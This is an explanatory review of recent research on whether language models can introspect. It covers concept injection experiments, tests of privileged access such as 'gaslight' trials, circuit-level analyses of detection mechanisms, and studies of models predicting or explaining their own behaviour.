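|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, but reports that it carried the one |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through the model's own output | A model works out that it is fixated on a topic after writing several sentences about it |
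| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state, and the description comes from this | Researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and "love" comes out as the next word |

The delivery robot's self-report fails the grounding criterion if it comes from the manual, and the internality criterion if it is inferred from trip records. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for it. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes", so he argues that it must first have registered something about its own state.

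### Injecting a concept

Lindsey calls his method concept injection. It has four steps:

1. **Record.** Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. **Subtract.** Take away the average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about bread. If a layer had only three activations, with values of (5, 1, 3) for bread and (4, 1, 1) on average, the vector would be (1, 0, 2).
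3. **Inject.** Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations while the model processes a different text. At strength 2, this adds (2, 0, 4).
4. **Ask.** The text explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the network. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

Another model graded the answers, counting a trial as a success only if the tested model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with 50 concepts when the injection was at the best strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and these were the most capable models in the study.

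Opus 4.1 never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so frequent false claims do not explain its 20 percent success rate. Injection also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. To test whether the model might claim an injection only as a way to mention the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 percent of trials.

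Most trials failed. The model usually did not report a weak injection, and a strong one could take over its answer. After an injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. Even successful answers often included details the experiment could not check, such as how the thought felt.

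### Prefilled answers and silent words

Users can sometimes write part of a model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey showed models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled their answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they typically called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for saying it. People do much the same when an experimenter secretly swaps the photograph they chose for another and asks them to explain their choice.

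Injecting an unrelated concept was less effective, and injecting the concept of bread after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its activations from before the word appeared, even though nobody had asked it to look for an injected thought. The most effective layer was a little over halfway through the network, earlier than in the main experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

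Lindsey also tested whether models could control their activations. He asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium vector. The match was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but often still stronger than for unrelated words. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the match faded by the final layer, so the word had practically no effect on the text. Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspective awareness. Similarly, the delivery robot can overwrite its battery threshold without reading it.

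### Signals that do not reach the answer

In the main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered, so the model might have been reacting to an ongoing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection* by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights, only while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether one had taken place, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The model could detect the injection only through what it had stored from its earlier processing.

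At first the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2 percent without it and 0.3 percent with it. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model can draw on its earlier processing, along with the summary of Lindsey's study. The probability rose to 39.9 percent with the injection, but only to 0.8 percent without it.

The model could probably detect injections even without the document. The logit lens estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. By this estimate, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Other prompts also brought out the signal. The highest accuracy, 84 percent, came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, combined with meaningless filler text.

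The document raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it in Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. The injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions this shift was larger than the one for the question about injection, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

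### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent. "Apple" made up 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses and was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, but the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

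The researchers then stopped the injection before Qwen started its answer. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. In another test, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones appeared about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. It names the right concept only when the continuing injection pushes it towards that word.

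Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found apparent evidence against this. They asked Qwen-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With their best prompt, the model was very accurate for some concepts, including "programming" (99.9 percent), but it never identified "cats" or "bread". However, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising that anything was injected. Naming the concept is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than reporting that something happened.

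Even those reports need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into itself. At one layer and injection strength where it reported injections into itself more often, an injection also led it to claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made any of these other claims at the same layers, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of its reports about itself but not all.

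### Tracing the circuit

Two studies looked for the parts of the network that produce the reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied the open model Gemma 3 27B. They broke its layers' computation into features that each respond to some pattern in the activations.

When nothing unusual happens, features called gates push the model towards answering "No". After an injection, a very large number of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, become active. Each responds when the activations shift in its own particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can report an injection.

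The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they reset the gates to the values they would have had without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model claimed an injection in up to 25.1 percent of runs. The gates account for much, but not all, of the difference between the answers.

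The circuit is more than a single direction that makes the model say "yes". For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors, with both positive and negative signs. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model reported an injection for both signs. If detection depended on one direction, at most one sign could have worked.

Gemma learned to tell injected trials from ordinary ones during later training. Before that, it claimed an injection in roughly 40 percent of trials whether or not there had been one. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But later training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at one setting rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent,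 and its rate of false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

Zou, Sun and colleagues reported a stricter test in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They gave three smaller models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first word of its answer. The text was the same with or without an injection, so it gave no clue to the answer.

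On average, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of ordinary trials. Some individual results were much worse. For example, when the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B answered "none" in only 13 percent of ordinary trials. The researchers had selected concepts on which the models did well in an earlier round, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

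The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it names. If the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with an injection at word 3, and the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection at word 7, the model would usually answer 7. If the gate heads instead had their outputs from a run with no injection, the model would tend to answer "none", even with location information in the router heads.

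Macar and colleagues, by contrast, had found that removing a whole layer of attention heads made little difference. The two results may be compatible, because finding the position of an injection requires moving information between positions, which attention heads do. The studies also used different models, and Zou and colleagues searched for heads that had an effect as a group.

### Could the answer come from the input?

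Singh and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the evidence did not yet establish introspection in a strong sense. In their view, the test must require privileged access, meaning the model cannot work out the answer from the input alone. The model's report must also come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state as such.

In some experiments, a model has to predict labels that researchers calculated from its own activations. In one of these, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, each with a label. It then labeled new descriptions more accurately than chance. The model could do this without looking at its activations if the labels largely follow whether an action is wrong, because it could then work them out from the descriptions.

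Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. In one version of the experiment, these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another, the researchers derived the labels from a pattern of activations unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, and the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

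In a second experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The models predicted labels for the strength of their own competing "beliefs" with 42 to 54 percent accuracy. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 48 to 57 percent. The models may still have used their activations, but their scores are not evidence that they did.

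### Gaslight trials

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct answer does not show which one the model detected.

"Gaslight trials" tested whether the model could distinguish a concept injected into its activations from one suggested by the prompt. In these trials, the experimenters did not change the activations directly, but opened the prompt with a series of lines such as "You can't stop thinking about [concept]." In one version of the test, the model could answer only that an injection had or had not occurred. In another, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

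| What happened | Gemma 3 27B, two options: "injection" | Llama 3.1 8B, two options: "injection" | Llama 3.1 70B, three options: "injection" | Llama 3.1 70B, three options: "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 19.6% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 10.9% | 35.8% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often on gaslight trials than on real ones. Llama 70B, given three options, was almost as likely to attribute a real injection to the prompt as to identify it correctly. It showed some sensitivity to the difference, since when it reported interference of either kind, it chose "injection" 52 percent of the time after an injection and 38 percent after a gaslight prompt. But the results varied greatly between concepts, and it did no better with other wording.

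These results show that the models' reports do not specifically track injections, but the models may still have monitored their states. A prompt that emphasizes apples also changes the activations, so a model might correctly detect an unusual focus on apples but misidentify its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could make this mistake.

The comparison may also have been unusually hard. For each open model, the researchers used the layer at which it detected injections best, which was between layers 2 and 8 for every model in the table. An injection this early in the model's processing may affect later layers much as unusual text would. Lindsey's best results came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject concepts into Claude, so they cannot check how it would do on gaslight trials.

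### What a second-order representation would be

Singh and colleagues explain their second condition using computational reflection. Every layer of a language model uses activations from earlier layers, just as any program uses the values in its memory. The question is whether any part of the network also represents those activations as the model's own, the way a 3-Lisp program can obtain a description of its own state.

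Accurate reports cannot settle this, as a simple rule shows:

```
if size(activations) > 50:
    print("My activations were altered.")
```

Consider a rule that outputs a sentence reporting an injection whenever a model's activations are larger than 50. If injections always push the activations above 50 and nothing else does, the rule is never wrong. Its output depends on the model's internal state and not on anything the model has already written. But we can fully explain the rule's behavior by saying that large activations trigger a sentence, without adding that the rule represents the activations as altered.

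Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of stronger evidence that a model inspects its own internal states. A signal of abnormal processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the network should use the signal, for example to make an answer more cautious. The signal should also be separable from any simple cue that accompanies it, such as the size of the activations.

Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as their concept vectors. The models located these random vectors less often than chance, so size alone cannot explain the reports. The evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues found respond to changes in many directions. Both circuit studies also separate the decision to report a change from the details of the report, which makes it less likely that the answer is just the injected concept put into words.

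Neither study shows that the signal does much beyond helping to produce the answer. Detectors that switch off a default "No" are far more complicated than the two-line rule, but together they could still be a rule of the same kind. Lindsey's prefilling experiment comes closer to showing the required use, since the model seems to use its earlier activations to decide whether to disown a word. However, that experiment worked best at a different layer, so it may not involve the same signal.

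Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, it is introspective if the report depends on the internal change through an internal process and is not a direct translation of the change into words. This is a reasonable answer to the objection from the gaslight trials, because information about one's state can be real without including its source, but it does not meet the demand for a representation that the rest of the system can use.

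### Learned tendencies

Some researchers ask models about their lasting tendencies instead of their momentary activations. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom wanted something like a flat or a refrigerator. Each choice depended on five attributes, which the researchers had randomly weighted for each person from −100 to 100. The models saw examples of the choices but never the weights.

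When asked in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the values behind their choices (0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match). The untrained models' answers did not correlate with those values, so common sense about what people like cannot explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for imaginary people not in those examples.

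Plunkett's team calls these numbers "weights", but they describe how the model chooses, not its network's weights. The model may also have learned a fact about each person's preferences from training on the choices, which it could recall without monitoring any decision. An outsider could estimate the same numbers by watching enough of the model's choices.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour, and the first did better. It could have done so by working out what it would say and then answering questions about that response. This method uses something the second model lacks, but it doesn't require the first model to represent the process that produces the response. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that a model predicts itself no better than one would expect given that it is the model most similar to itself.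 They propose that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

### Training models to explain themselves

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their internal features and the causal structure of their computations. Models explained their own internals better than other models explained them, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access.

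Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from how the models are built. A model already computes with activations in its own format, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them. Similarly, a secretary can read her own shorthand more easily than a colleague can, without any special insight into how she wrote it. The objection means that doing better than another model is not evidence of a separate ability to inspect oneself, though the explanations are no less accurate or useful.

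Training also makes it harder to tell whether a report depends on the state it describes. Adam Morris and Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes both a state and an accurate report of it, without the state causing the report. For example, training a model on risky bets might make it reckless and separately teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking". If researchers later removed the recklessness, the model would still say the sentence. Morris and Plunkett consider detecting injected thoughts the strongest existing test against this problem, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

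Training can make detection much more reliable. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model with 32 billion weights that detected 95.5 percent of injections, with no false claims. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may install a mechanism for one task and reveal little about what the model could do before. Macar and colleagues partly address this concern by training only a single fixed list of numbers, which they added to Gemma's activations at one layer. Detection of concepts not used in the training rose by up to 75 percentage points, still with no false claims. Such a small addition is more likely to amplify an existing mechanism than to build a new one, though it may simply make the model more willing to answer "yes" when it has some evidence.

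### Explaining a method

The evidence is weakest for a model's account of how it reached an answer. Lindsey describes a test by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two possible rules they would apply to a situation. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

A model that says it added two numbers by carrying the one might be repeating how textbooks explain addition. The explanation could still be correct, since the model might add that way. To find out whether the explanation depends on the calculation, researchers would have to trace the steps inside the network, change one, and see whether the explanation changed too.
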